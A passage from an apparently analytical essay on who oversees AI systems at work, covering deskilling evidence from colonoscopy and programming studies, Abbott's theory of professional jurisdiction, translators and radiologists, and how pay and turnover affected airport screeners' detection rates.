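An operator who takes over also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. The usual actions may not work, because something has already gone wrong. The operator therefore needs more skill than average and a lighter workload, but lack of practice has reduced their skill and the emergency has increased their workload.

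Asking the operator only to watch, and to call a supervisor if something seems wrong, doesn't solve this problem, because the supervisor's skills fade in the same way. People can also watch effectively for only about half an hour before their attention declines (the "vigilance decrement"), according to research that Bainbridge cites. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge called the operator's job "an impossible task" if engineers installed the computer because it decides faster and better than a person. The operator then cannot check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

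The remaining job is "very boring but very responsible", with no opportunity to gain or keep the abilities needed to handle the responsibility. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present during the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

A worker's status also depends largely on skill. Bainbridge observed that operators who lose their skills may insist on high pay as the last symbol of a status that the job's content no longer justifies. This remark is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. If an operator needs exceptional skill in an emergency, high pay may be fair, just as it is fair to pay firefighters for shifts spent at the station. High pay becomes hard to defend only when the operator can no longer do what the emergency requires, and in Bainbridge's account that is largely the job designer's fault.

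The paper draws on engineering studies but doesn't measure how quickly skills fade. Its argument applies most directly to AI systems that a person may have to take over within seconds. A benefits reviewer never has to steady a process by hand, so losing manual timing doesn't matter. But the reviewer's knowledge can still fade, and *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) restates the consequence that unskilled monitors would not know what to look for.

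### Doctors whose AI was switched off

Colonoscopy is one of the few kinds of work in which researchers have compared professionals' unaided performance before and after they used AI. The doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

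Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. They compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction and the three months after it. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true loss could be small or severe.

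Something other than AI may have caused the fall in detection rates. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that busier or more tired doctors might find less. Osmani also doubted that such experienced people could lose skill in three months, and suggested that they might just have changed their habits. Rates fell furthest at the two centres where they had started highest, which Budzyń and colleagues concede could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to drop back.

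Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter under the same title, interpret the drop as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably handles part of a task, people practise that part less and attend to other parts. This need not be harmful if the organisation keeps up the skills it would need without the tool. In reply, Budzyń and two colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating.

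*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors and measure | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI, after exposure |
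|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced; any adenoma | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced; polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced; polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Norway, neither group's unaided rate changed significantly. The inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each examination, because those who had found more from the start did a larger share of the last phase. In Poland, doctors found less even with AI than they had found alone before, although that difference was not statistically significant. A loss of skill that the software only partly made up for would explain this, but so would a heavier workload that lowered the rates both with and without AI.

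The Norwegian design is stronger because each doctor went through all three phases, but three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The study would also miss a loss confined to growths under 5 millimetres. The Polish drop may have been such a loss, since the number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed. A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors at a single centre for three years and covered over 4,700 matched cases. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), it found no decline in the doctors' performance when they worked without AI, though the team included developers of the software.

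These results make a large, rapid loss of skill among experienced doctors look less likely than it did from the Polish figures alone. They are weaker evidence about overseers who never work unaided, because the Polish doctors still did about half their examinations without AI, and the doctors in Okumura's study also continued to do some without it.

### Programmers and students who learn with AI

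The experienced doctors had their skill before the software arrived, but people who learn a job with AI may never acquire it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which software engineers learned an unfamiliar code library with or without an AI assistant. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish significantly faster. The gap in scores was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, so if scores followed a bell curve, the average engineer in the AI group would rank below about 77% of those who worked without AI.

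Screen recordings suggested that using AI reduced learning for engineers who delegated the work to it, but not for those who engaged with the material. The engineers chose their own approach, though, so those who delegated may have been less interested in the library to begin with.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested whether 55 students remembered their own code. Immediately after the session, 85% of those who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 48% of those who had used AI. Poor recall suggests that many students submitted code they had not thought much about. It does not by itself mean poor checking, because an overseer would have the code on screen.

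AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), one study session without AI raised students' scores on a later test by about one standard deviation. Access to AI added roughly a quarter of that, and some of that extra gain remained a week afterwards. By contrast, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes trials with 1,222 people in which AI improved immediate performance but harmed later unaided work, mainly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

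An employer would struggle to tell from AI-assisted work how skilled a worker is without AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute unaided, against 3.86 for those who had not asked. Their scores while using AI overstated what they could do alone. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site and concluded that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted output but have acquired very different levels of skill.

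### When checking needs the skill of doing

These studies mostly tested people working without AI, which is a different task from overseeing it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) treats the two tasks as nearly the same and argues that oversight "stops being a safeguard and becomes a signature" once overseers cannot do the work unaided.

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Programmers can often check code by running it, as long as the test exercises the faulty part. Choosing a good test still takes knowledge of what could go wrong.

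Other checks amount to doing the job again. Colonoscopy software can mark normal tissue by mistake, or it can miss a growth. The doctor can reject a false mark by examining only the marked spot, but has to search the whole bowel to catch a missed growth, as if the software were not there. The detection rate without AI measures that ability, so a doctor who gets worse at finding growths unaided also gets worse at catching the ones the software misses.

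The loss of skill can be hard to see in the overall results. Suppose software marks 900 of 1,000 growths, and the doctor checking its work would find 70% of growths alone. If the growths the software misses are no harder for a person to see, the doctor finds 70 of the remaining 100, which brings the share found to 97%. If the doctor's unaided rate falls to 55%, the number missed rises by half, from 30 to 45, but the share found drops only to 95.5%.

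With the software, even the weaker doctor finds far more growths than the stronger doctor would alone, so patients can be better off overall while oversight gets worse. But the loss of skill becomes dangerous if the software deteriorates. If an update left it marking only 500 of the 1,000 growths, the stronger doctor would miss 150 and the weaker one 225.

Overseers need to know how an AI system tends to fail as well as how to do the task, and doing the task by hand does not teach them how the system fails. In the mammogram experiment that the EDPS cites, wrong AI suggestions misled even experienced radiologists. A colleague who writes a fluent, well-organised report has usually understood the case, for example, but an AI system can write one just as fluently about a case it has got wrong. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit doctors' performance with and without AI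 separately, because a doctor may be good at one and poor at the other.

| What the overseer has to do | Example | How much skill at the task it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm an answer by an easier route | Multiply two factors; run a test | Little, if the test covers the fault |
| Reject something the system has pointed out | A mark on normal tissue | Enough to recognise a mistake |
| Notice something the system has left out | An unmarked growth; a missing contract clause | Nearly all of it |
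| Take over during a failure | An unstable chemical process | All of it, under pressure |
| Spot a pattern of errors across many cases | One group of claimants refused too often | Some, plus statistics and knowledge of the system |

A direct test of whether deskilling weakens oversight would compare people who had spent a year checking AI output with similar people who had spent it doing the work themselves. Both groups would review the same outputs, some with planted faults, and researchers would count the faults each group caught. The mammogram experiment included wrong suggestions but did not compare readers before and after long use of AI. The colonoscopy studies made that comparison but judged deskilling by what doctors found with the software off.

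Until such results exist, an employer can at least ask which errors its system tends to make. If the welfare office's system mostly makes arithmetic errors, a contractor with a calculator and brief training may catch them. If it tends to overlook a medical letter halfway through the file, the checker needs to be able to read a file as a caseworker does.

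## Professional jurisdiction and which occupation gets the oversight work

The welfare office could give the job of checking its AI system to its caseworkers, to outside contractors, to AI engineers or to compliance staff. Cost and skill will influence the choice, but so will any group's recognised claim to the work. Sociologists call such a claim a jurisdiction. Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) sets out the standard theory of how occupations win and lose jurisdictions.

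### How occupations compete for tasks

In Abbott's theory, occupations compete for control of tasks. A new technology can start a contest by weakening an existing claim or creating work that nobody controls yet. An occupation supports its claim by showing that its knowledge lets it "classify a problem", reason about it and act on it (Abbott, quoted in *Muscling in and Making Space*).

Abbott thought that abstract knowledge distinguishes professions from other occupations. *The professions as an object of study* (2008) quotes the argument that beauticians can obtain licences and estate agents can write ethics codes, but only a group with abstract knowledge can redefine its problems and take over new ones. A doctor's understanding of disease applies to conditions first described after the doctor trained. An overseer who knows only how to operate one AI tool has no similar basis for claiming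 the work of overseeing the next one.

An occupation can lose work to another more easily when the knowledge involved can be written down as rules. *The system of professions*, a review of Abbott's book of the same name, gives the example of library cataloguing, an esoteric skill that passed to clerical staff after librarians codified it.

Few contests end with one occupation in full control. *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries* (Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues, 2011) lists five settlements Abbott described that fall short of full control. In the table, the first two examples of AI oversight are real and the others are invented.

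| Settlement | What it means | Example in AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Full jurisdiction | One occupation controls the task | In California, only licensed clinicians may deny care as medically unnecessary |
| Subordination | One occupation directs others who do part of the work | Radiographers correct an AI system's outlines of a patient's organs, and a cancer doctor approves them |
| Intellectual jurisdiction | One occupation controls the knowledge but lets others practise | Doctors write the protocol that nurses follow when they check a triage tool |
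| Division of labour | Occupations split a task into parts of equal standing | Caseworkers review single claims, and statisticians review error rates across all claims |
| Advisory jurisdiction | One occupation may interpret or partly modify what another does | A compliance officer can attach conditions to a launch but cannot stop it |
| Client differentiation | Different groups serve different clients | Senior bankers review AI recommendations on company loans, and contractors review those on small personal loans |

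The settlement affects which errors get corrected. Client differentiation, for example, can leave the poorest customers with the most hurried reviewers.

Kroezen and colleagues found that doctors kept most of the control over prescribing in most of the countries they studied. Nurses seemed to gain more extensive prescribing rights where the main motive was efficiency. If that pattern carries over to AI, pressure to cut costs could widen the group allowed to sign off its output.

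### Why a profession might keep the signature and hand down the checking

Abbott's earlier article *Status and Status Strain in the Professions* (1981) argues that professionals give the most status to colleagues whose work is furthest from the messiness of clients' lives. A barrister who receives a neat question of law ranks above the solicitor who sat with the distressed client and worked out what the question was. The public, by contrast, often admires the people who deal with trouble directly.

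The Chicago sociologist Everett Hughes used the term "dirty work" for tasks that people in an occupation feel are beneath them. Schneewind (2024), in *The Social Drama of Daily Work*, explains that such work need not involve dirt. Surgeons accept blood as part of operating but would take offence at having to mop it off the floor. Editors in late imperial China passed copyediting to lower-ranked staff, and university professors hate grading. Occupations tend to pass these tasks to juniors or to other occupations, and new, lower-status occupations form to do them.

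Copyediting and grading resemble AI oversight, since both involve checking someone else's work for faults. Abbott and Hughes together therefore suggest that an established profession will keep the right to sign AI-assisted work, which carries authority and often the fee, and will hand the line-by-line checking to people with less status.

The law gives professions another reason to keep the signature. Many professional statutes place duties on a registered human, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out, so software cannot take over the registration. The EU's AI Act also exempts publishers from labelling AI-generated text on matters of public interest if a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) warns that such formal control differs from meaningful oversight.

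Law firms already separate signing a document from checking it. American professional rules make partners and supervising lawyers responsible for ensuring that subordinates meet professional obligations. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) mentions a senior lawyer in Massachusetts who tried to blame "interns" for fictitious AI-generated citations. By that account, juniors prepared the document and the person responsible for it failed to verify their work.

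The prediction may be wrong. Liu (2020) argues in *Professional Impurities* that professionals often accept dirty work, and that some of it raises their status. *Work and honor in the law* compares Abbott's view with a rival theory that lawyers gain prestige from serving powerful clients. If that theory is right, checking an AI system's work on a bank merger could carry more prestige than drafting a will by hand.

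Hughes's approach also requires asking workers what they resent. Raymond Gold interviewed 37 Chicago janitors in 1949 and 1950 and found that they hated handling garbage, but resented skilled repairs just as much when tenants demanded them at all hours. They took pride in running their own day and disliked being interrupted. Overseers may mind checking AI output less if they control when and how they do it.

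### How translators became editors

Translators faced capable machines earlier than most skilled workers did. Many translation agencies now send them machine drafts to correct, a task called post-editing. Most countries let anyone work as a translator, so translators had no legal way to keep the drafting for themselves. Sworn translators, whose stamp makes a document official in countries such as Germany and Spain, are an exception.

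Agencies usually pay less per word for post-editing, on the grounds that it takes less time. If post-editing pays a fraction *r* of the normal rate and takes a fraction *t* of the normal time, hourly earnings are *r*/*t* times their normal level. In a 2010 test at the software company Autodesk, Plitt and Masselot found that post-editing took 43% less time than translating. At 60% of the normal rate, a translator who saved that much time would earn about 5% more an hour. One who saved only 20%, because the draft was poor or the text was difficult, would earn 25% less, so the translator bears the cost of a bad draft.

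Silvia Terribile's *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (2024) analysed 90 million words that 879 linguists had worked on for one company. Post-editing was usually faster, but the amount of text an editor changed poorly predicted how long the job took. An editor who changes nothing may still have compared every sentence with the original, and an agency that paid by the number of changes would pay nothing for that checking.

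The evidence on the quality of post-edited translations is mixed. In the Autodesk test, reviewers found fewer mistakes in them than in ordinary translations. But Antonio Toral reported in 2019 that post-edited texts used simpler and more uniform language and followed the source text more closely. An editor can remove errors from a draft without turning it into what a translator would have written. Both studies used older systems, so the differences may have changed.

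Translators' incomes appear to have fallen. In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36% of translators said they had lost work to generative AI and 43% said it had reduced their income. Those who had lost work may have been more likely to respond. Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) avoided that problem by comparing local labour markets in the US. They estimated that each extra percentage point of Google Translate use lowered translator employment growth by about 0.7 percentage points.

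The job of checking machine translations went to the translators who had previously done the work themselves, because they had no lower-paid occupation to pass it to and no power to refuse it. Officially, the level of skill required did not fall. ISO 18587, a voluntary international standard from 2017, sets much the same qualifications for post-editors as for translators.

*The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (2026) argues that an occupation is more likely to keep a real ability to check work if it has a strong professional association and its failures are immediately visible and catastrophic. Translators' associations generally cannot stop outsiders from working, and readers of a clumsily translated product manual may never learn that the original was clearer.

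### How doctors kept control

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. In 2025 Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that American programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology training places and that radiologists earned $520,000 a year on average. US law allows only qualified physicians to interpret mammograms. In a large Swedish mammography trial, at least one radiologist read every scan, and software helped decide whether a second radiologist read it too.

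Radiologists therefore kept signing the reports, as predicted, but they also kept most of the checking, most likely because the two are hard to separate. As in colonoscopy, catching what the software missed means searching the whole image, which is the skilled task radiologists already claimed. American insurers also pay for each interpretation, so a radiologist who handed off the reading would lose the fee.

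*Implementing AI in Radiotherapy* (Baeza, Hindmarsh and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews by Scarbrough and colleagues in which radiologists saw AI as an antagonist that interfered with their work and challenged their jurisdiction. Healthcare managers hoped AI would let them treat more patients, or treat patients faster.

Baeza and colleagues interviewed 32 staff at five English cancer centres and found them more receptive to AI. Before radiotherapy, staff outline the healthy organs near a tumour on up to a hundred images so that the beam can avoid those organs. One scientist said this took half an hour to two hours per patient by hand, and five or ten minutes with AI. Radiographers and other staff work on the outlines, and the oncologist, the doctor in charge of the treatment, approves them.

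This reverses part of the prediction, because the staff regarded the drawing as the tedious part and kept the checking. Baeza and colleagues call it a "partial discard", in which professionals give away the first draft of a task but keep the task itself. Oncologists had done something similar before AI, when they let radiographers draft the outlines of certain organs, so the software entered at the bottom of an existing hierarchy.

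The tool's obvious mistakes helped staff to accept it. It confused left and right when patients lay face down, and it sometimes drew the top of the thigh bone outside the body. One oncologist estimated that about three-quarters of its outlines needed no change, a quarter needed small corrections and perhaps 2% needed redoing from scratch. These errors gave staff a clear reason to say they were still needed. As the tool improves, its errors will probably become rarer and harder to see, which would make that reason less convincing and checking more difficult.

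The study recorded what staff thought of the tool, not how many errors they missed, but it suggests one way errors could get through. Staff who prepared the outlines said they relied on the oncologist's later review, while oncologists are short of time and may assume that their colleagues have already checked the outlines closely.

Specialist doctors have also lost some ground on routine cases. In 2018 US regulators authorised IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease in clinics without an eye specialist. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for software that reports healthy chest X-rays without a radiologist. *Situating Multidisciplinary Practice Within Social History* (Nnona, 2006) describes an older version of this process. English physicians concentrated on middle- and upper-class patients and left everyone else to surgeons and apothecaries, who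 had established a claim to a share of medicine by the end of the nineteenth century.

### Domain experts, AI specialists and compliance staff

In the welfare office, caseworkers know the task, AI specialists know the system, and compliance staff know the rules. Suppose an update makes the system ignore scanned letters, so it starts refusing people who sent their medical evidence on paper.

A caseworker who reads the file would notice the letter the system ignored and know that it changes the decision. But the caseworker sees one claim at a time and could mistake the error for a one-off. An AI specialist could compare refusals before and after the update and trace the rise to scanned documents. But if paper evidence were rare, the overall refusal rate would barely change. The specialist also might not know that a particular letter should have settled a claim.

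A compliance officer would confirm that every claimant received reasons and notice of the right to appeal, and could pass the whole batch because the paperwork was complete. But the same officer might be the only one to object if the system used a claimant's nationality unlawfully. The caseworker might not know the system used it, and the specialist might consider it a useful predictor.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, show why knowing the task may not be enough to oversee an AI system. They gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as finding the system's weak areas and checking those. The workshops did not establish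 which approach caught the most errors.

Abbott's theory also helps predict which of the three claims will last. Nnona, drawing on Abbott, argues that a claim based on an object, such as the computer, is weaker than one based on an activity, because the object may change or disappear. An AI specialist whose expertise is in one model has to start again when the vendor replaces it. Expertise in testing any model, by sampling its output and measuring its error rates, would last longer. Demand for compliance staff depends on legislators, who can postpone a duty, as the EU did with its high-risk rules. Caseworkers base their claim on an activity that will continue, but the claim will weaken if new recruits never learn to decide cases themselves.

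The review of Abbott's book concludes that his theory can show where contests will arise but not how they will end. In *An ideal-typical model for comparing interprofessional relations and skill mix*, Schönfelder and Nilsen (2016) add that the theory's concept of jurisdiction lacks testable parameters. The prediction about signatures and checking is therefore one plausible reading of Abbott and Hughes. The doctors' case suggests that it holds mainly where someone can check the output without repeating the professional's judgement.

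### What employers and software vendors decide

A serious objection to this is that professions no longer decide who does what. A manager buys an AI system, the vendor designs the screen, and the overseer does whatever work remains. The contractor who reviews 400 benefit cases can only accept or query a recommendation because the software offers no other option. Anthropic's engineers began supervising agents without needing approval from any professional body.

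Abbott's account allows for some of this. It treats the workplace as a separate arena from public opinion and the law, and an occupation can win in one and lose in another. Nnona explains that newcomers usually begin in the workplace, where they can show they can do the job before anyone organises against them. Psychologists, for instance, started by administering tests in a field that psychiatrists dominated, then claimed a role in treatment, and eventually won government recognition as independent providers.

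Formal boundaries also blur in daily work. Schneewind describes how Hughes saw the nurse as the doctor's "lieutenant", who outwardly defers but sometimes has to decide first and get the doctor's approval afterwards. A radiographer or junior lawyer who checks AI output could be in the same position, making decisions that someone else signs.

Even so, in Abbott's account of the workplace, it is occupations that compete for work. An employer that divides a job between software and contractors is not claiming the work for any occupation, and the contractors may never meet, let alone organise. The objection is therefore persuasive for translators, data raters and software engineers, who have little legal protection for their claims to the work.

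It is weaker where a licence protects the work. In Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025), the law professor Rebecca Allensworth recalls that Tennessee's board for alarm installers told a programmer who sold face-recognition software that he needed an installer's licence. The delay effectively ended the business. A licensing board can still keep a technology company out, then, though Allensworth offers the case as an example of a board getting in the way of useful technology.

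However, a licence does not give a profession control over its workload, as California's law on denials of care illustrates. Caseworkers in the invented welfare office do not even have a licence. When the software contract comes up for renewal, the office could move the checking to contractors, and the caseworkers could oppose the change only as employees, through a union if they had one.

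## Status, pay and the quality of the job

If the welfare office moved its checking to contractors, the checkers' pay, prestige and job quality would probably change. Pay means wages and benefits, and prestige is how much other people respect the occupation. Job quality covers the content of the work, such as how varied it is, how much choice the worker has, and whether the worker can see any result.

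A job's status, pay and quality often don't match. Anthropic's engineers have high pay and prestige, but their agents interrupt them all day. A literary translator can have prestige and absorbing work on a low income. The plant operators Bainbridge described might insist on high pay after their job had stopped requiring most of its skill.

Each could affect how many faults an overseer catches, by four routes:

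| Route | Pay | Prestige | Job quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | Attracts people with better alternatives | Attracts people with a choice of careers | Small effect, since outsiders can't easily see it |
| Who stays | Fewer people leave for a better wage | Leaving means giving up a respected title | Fewer people leave out of boredom |
| How hard they look | They have more to lose if someone catches them coasting | They want to live up to the role | Variety holds attention, and visible results give a reason to try |
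| Whether they dare to object | Could go either way, since a good wage is also worth protecting from an annoyed manager | Managers take the objection more seriously | They have the time and freedom to follow up a doubt |

The first three routes mainly affect how well reviewers spot faults, and the last affects how readily they object. An employer could therefore pay for reviewers who are better at spotting faults and still catch few, because the reviewers keep quiet about the ones they notice.

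### Why an enforcer might need more than the market wage

The standard economic argument for paying enforcers well comes from *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974). The economist Ben Olken, in *Corruption Lecture*, gives a simple version. An inspector earns a wage *w* and could earn *v* elsewhere. Someone offers the inspector a bribe *b*. With probability *p* the employer finds out, and the inspector loses the job and earns *v*. Otherwise the inspector keeps both the wage and the bribe. Taking the bribe doesn't pay if

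*w* ≥ *pv* + (1 − *p*)(*b* + *w*), which rearranges to *w* − *v* ≥ *b*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

The left side is the premium over the market wage. For a bribe of $1,000, the premium has to be $1,000 if the employer catches half of all bribes, $9,000 if it catches one in ten, and $99,000 if it catches one in a hundred. This version covers only one period. An inspector who expects to keep a good job for years has more to lose, so a smaller premium would be enough.

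Becker and Stigler suggested that the employer could recover the wage premium by charging inspectors an entry fee, so that over a career they earn only the market wage. Olken points out that a high fee would tempt the employer to dismiss honest inspectors and charge their replacements the fee again.

Few people bribe overseers of AI. The usual temptation is to click "accept" without reading, so *b* becomes the value of an easier day. A pay premium then improves attention only if somebody notices missed faults and the overseer suffers consequences for them. Prestige can partly substitute for pay, because someone who loses a respected job also loses the respect.

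The premium also gives workers a stronger reason to avoid whatever the employer actually punishes. Suppose the agency doubles the contractor's wage but still dismisses people who miss the quota of 400 cases a day. The contractor now has more to lose by slowing down to read a file, so the raise could lead to fewer objections.

Olken describes a test of the theory in the public hospitals of Buenos Aires, where a crackdown on corruption began in 1996. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003) compared the prices that hospitals paid for identical supplies. Prices fell by 14.6% when monitoring was most intense, and were still 9.7% below their old level after it eased. Purchasing officers' pay made no detectable difference at the height of the crackdown. In the later phase, officers whose pay was 10% higher relative to what they could earn elsewhere cut prices by about 2.4 percentage points more. This fits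 the model, in which near-certain detection deters even badly paid officers and pay matters more when detection is less certain, though Olken doubts that the study settles the question.

Inspection doesn't guarantee a penalty. In an experiment in Indonesian villages, Olken raised the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100%. The share of road-building money that went missing fell only from about 28% to 19%. Auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but what they found was mostly poor paperwork rather than proof of theft.

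A pay rise can also fail outright. Ghana doubled police salaries in 2010, partly to reduce bribe-taking on its roads. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang (2016), in *Do higher salaries lower petty corruption?*, used records of bribes from truck journeys and found that the police put more effort into collecting bribes and took more money. Becker and Stigler's argument could explain a lack of improvement, if officers still ran little risk of dismissal, but it doesn't explain an increase. Many cross-country and laboratory studies had found that higher pay reduces corruption, according to the research centre IGC's *Can raising salaries reduce police corruption in Ghana?*

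Higher pay might attract people who care less about the work itself. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) advertised jobs on a Mexican rural works programme and randomly offered 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month, depending on where people had seen the advertisement. Applicants at the higher wage scored slightly higher on a measure of public service motivation, but about 51% had done charity work in the past year, compared with 60.5% at the lower wage. The experiment gives little reason to fear that good pay drives away public-spirited applicants, though it covered a different kind of job from checking.

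### Airport screeners before 2001

American airport screening is a badly paid monitoring job with a long record. Screeners look for weapons among a long run of harmless items, much as overseers of AI look for rare errors. In 1999 they checked more than 2 million people a day and found 1,570 firearms, according to *Aviation Security* (2000), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. With about 18,000 screeners, that is roughly one firearm per screener every eleven years.

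Airlines were responsible for screening, and most of them hired security companies to do it. Foreign officials told GAO that these companies competed to be the lowest bidder, which held wages down. Dillingham's *Vulnerabilities in, and Alternatives for, Preboard Screening Security Operations* reported that some companies at 14 of the 19 largest airports started screeners at $6 an hour or less, and that some at five of those airports paid the federal minimum of $5.15. At one airport, screeners started at $6.25 while a fast-food restaurant in the same building paid $7. The wage premium that Becker and Stigler describe was therefore negative there, and dismissal was hardly a threat.

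Turnover among screeners at the 19 airports averaged 126% between May 1998 and April 1999, which means an average stay of about nine and a half months. Turnover ranged from 37% in Honolulu to 416% in St Louis. One airport trained 993 screeners in about a year and still employed 142 of them at the end. An earlier study found that about 90% of the screeners at any checkpoint had less than six months' experience.

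The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent agents through airport checkpoints with hidden test objects, and screeners missed 13% of them in 1978 and 20% in 1987. Dillingham reported that detection kept declining between 1991 and 1999, and fell further as the tests more closely resembled what a terrorist might do. In 1979, a task force of officials and airlines had already blamed turnover, low pay and inadequate training.

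That explanation is plausible, but the monotony of the job and a lack of attention to applicants' aptitude could also have contributed. Comparing airports might have helped to separate these causes. If turnover damages detection, St Louis should have done much worse than Honolulu, but the FAA stopped releasing test results in 1997.

### A test against foreign screeners

GAO also visited five countries whose screeners had a good reputation. Turnover was about 50% or less in all of them, and under 4% at Belgium's main airport. In 1998 the FAA and one of these countries tested their screeners with the same objects and procedures. The other country's screeners detected more than twice the share of objects that the American screeners did. The American screeners must therefore have caught fewer than half, compared with 80% in the 1987 tests. That gap suggests that the joint test used harder objects,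 although American screeners may also have got worse.

It is tempting to credit the foreign result to better pay. But the country's identity is secret, and the five paid very different wages:

| Country | Approximate hourly pay in US dollars | Training before or during the first months |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $5.15 to slightly above | 12 hours in class, 40 on the job |
| Canada | $5.34 to start | 20 hours in class, 40 on the job |
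| France | $5.80 to start, at one company | 60 hours, then 20 on the job |
| Netherlands | $7.50 minimum | Security guard certificate, 40 hours' specialised training, two months on the job |
| United Kingdom | $8 | Not given |
| Belgium | $14–15 | 40 hours, plus 4–64 hours on specific topics |

If the country in the joint test was Canada or France, its screeners earned little more than Americans did, although they had public health insurance that many American workers lacked. The five countries also let only ticketed passengers through checkpoints, so screeners had fewer people to check, and three of the countries routinely searched passengers by hand after an alarm. British officials said that varied duties improved motivation. The joint test therefore shows that screeners could do much better than the Americans did, but it does not show whether higher pay would have improved the Americans'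 performance.

### After screening became a federal job

After the September 2001 attacks, Congress moved airport screening to a new federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), and raised hiring and training standards. Five airports kept private screeners in a trial. In April 2004, Rabkin told Congress that private and federal screeners had performed similarly in covert tests and that both had weaknesses (*Private Screening Contractors Have Little Flexibility to Implement Innovative Approaches*, 2004).

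This comparison provides almost no evidence about the effects of pay, because the law required the private companies to match federal pay and benefits. The companies also had to follow the same procedures and hire through the same assessment centres. The comparison is closer to a test of prestige, since the private screeners did about as well without the status of a federal officer. But TSA had not chosen its tests at random, and Rabkin warned against generalising from the results.

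*Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported in June 2015 that TSA screeners had failed 67 of 70 covert tests. The testers worked for the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, and deliberately tried to get past the screening. Officials confirmed the figure to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*.

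Set beside the 20% that screeners missed in 1987, a failure rate of 96% seems to show that a better-paid federal workforce did nearly five times worse. The two figures measure different things, though:

| Tests | Who did the screening | What the testers did | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Low-paid private screeners | Hid standard objects, such as guns | 13% missed |
| 1987 | Low-paid private screeners | The same type of test | 20% missed |
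| 1991–1999 | Low-paid private screeners | Made the tests more realistic over time | Declining detection, no rates |
| Joint test, 1998 | American and foreign screeners | Used the same objects in both countries | Foreign rate more than twice as high |
| Reported in 2004 | Federal and private screeners with matched pay | Tried to smuggle threats past screeners | Similar results, no rates |
| Reported in 2015 | Federal screeners | Set out to beat the system | 67 of 70 missed |

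The equipment had also changed. Early screeners relied on X-ray machines and metal detectors, but the 2015 investigation also tested software that interprets body scans (Roth, 2016, *Frustrated Travelers*). A screener may miss an object because the software never marks it. John Roth, then the inspector general, blamed technology and TSA's procedures as well as human error (The Washington Times, 2015). The public cannot tell how much each contributed, because TSA classifies the results and any analysis of trends.

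Even tests by a single agency can mislead if the mix of objects changes. The FAA combined its results for standard objects and for mock bombs, which are harder to spot. In 1999 it used proportionally more standard objects, and the combined detection rate rose even though the rate for each type had fallen. Suppose screeners catch 80% of standard objects and 40% of mock bombs one year, and 78% and 38% the next. If testers use equal numbers of each the first year but four standard objects for every mock bomb the second, the combined rate rises from 60% to 70%.

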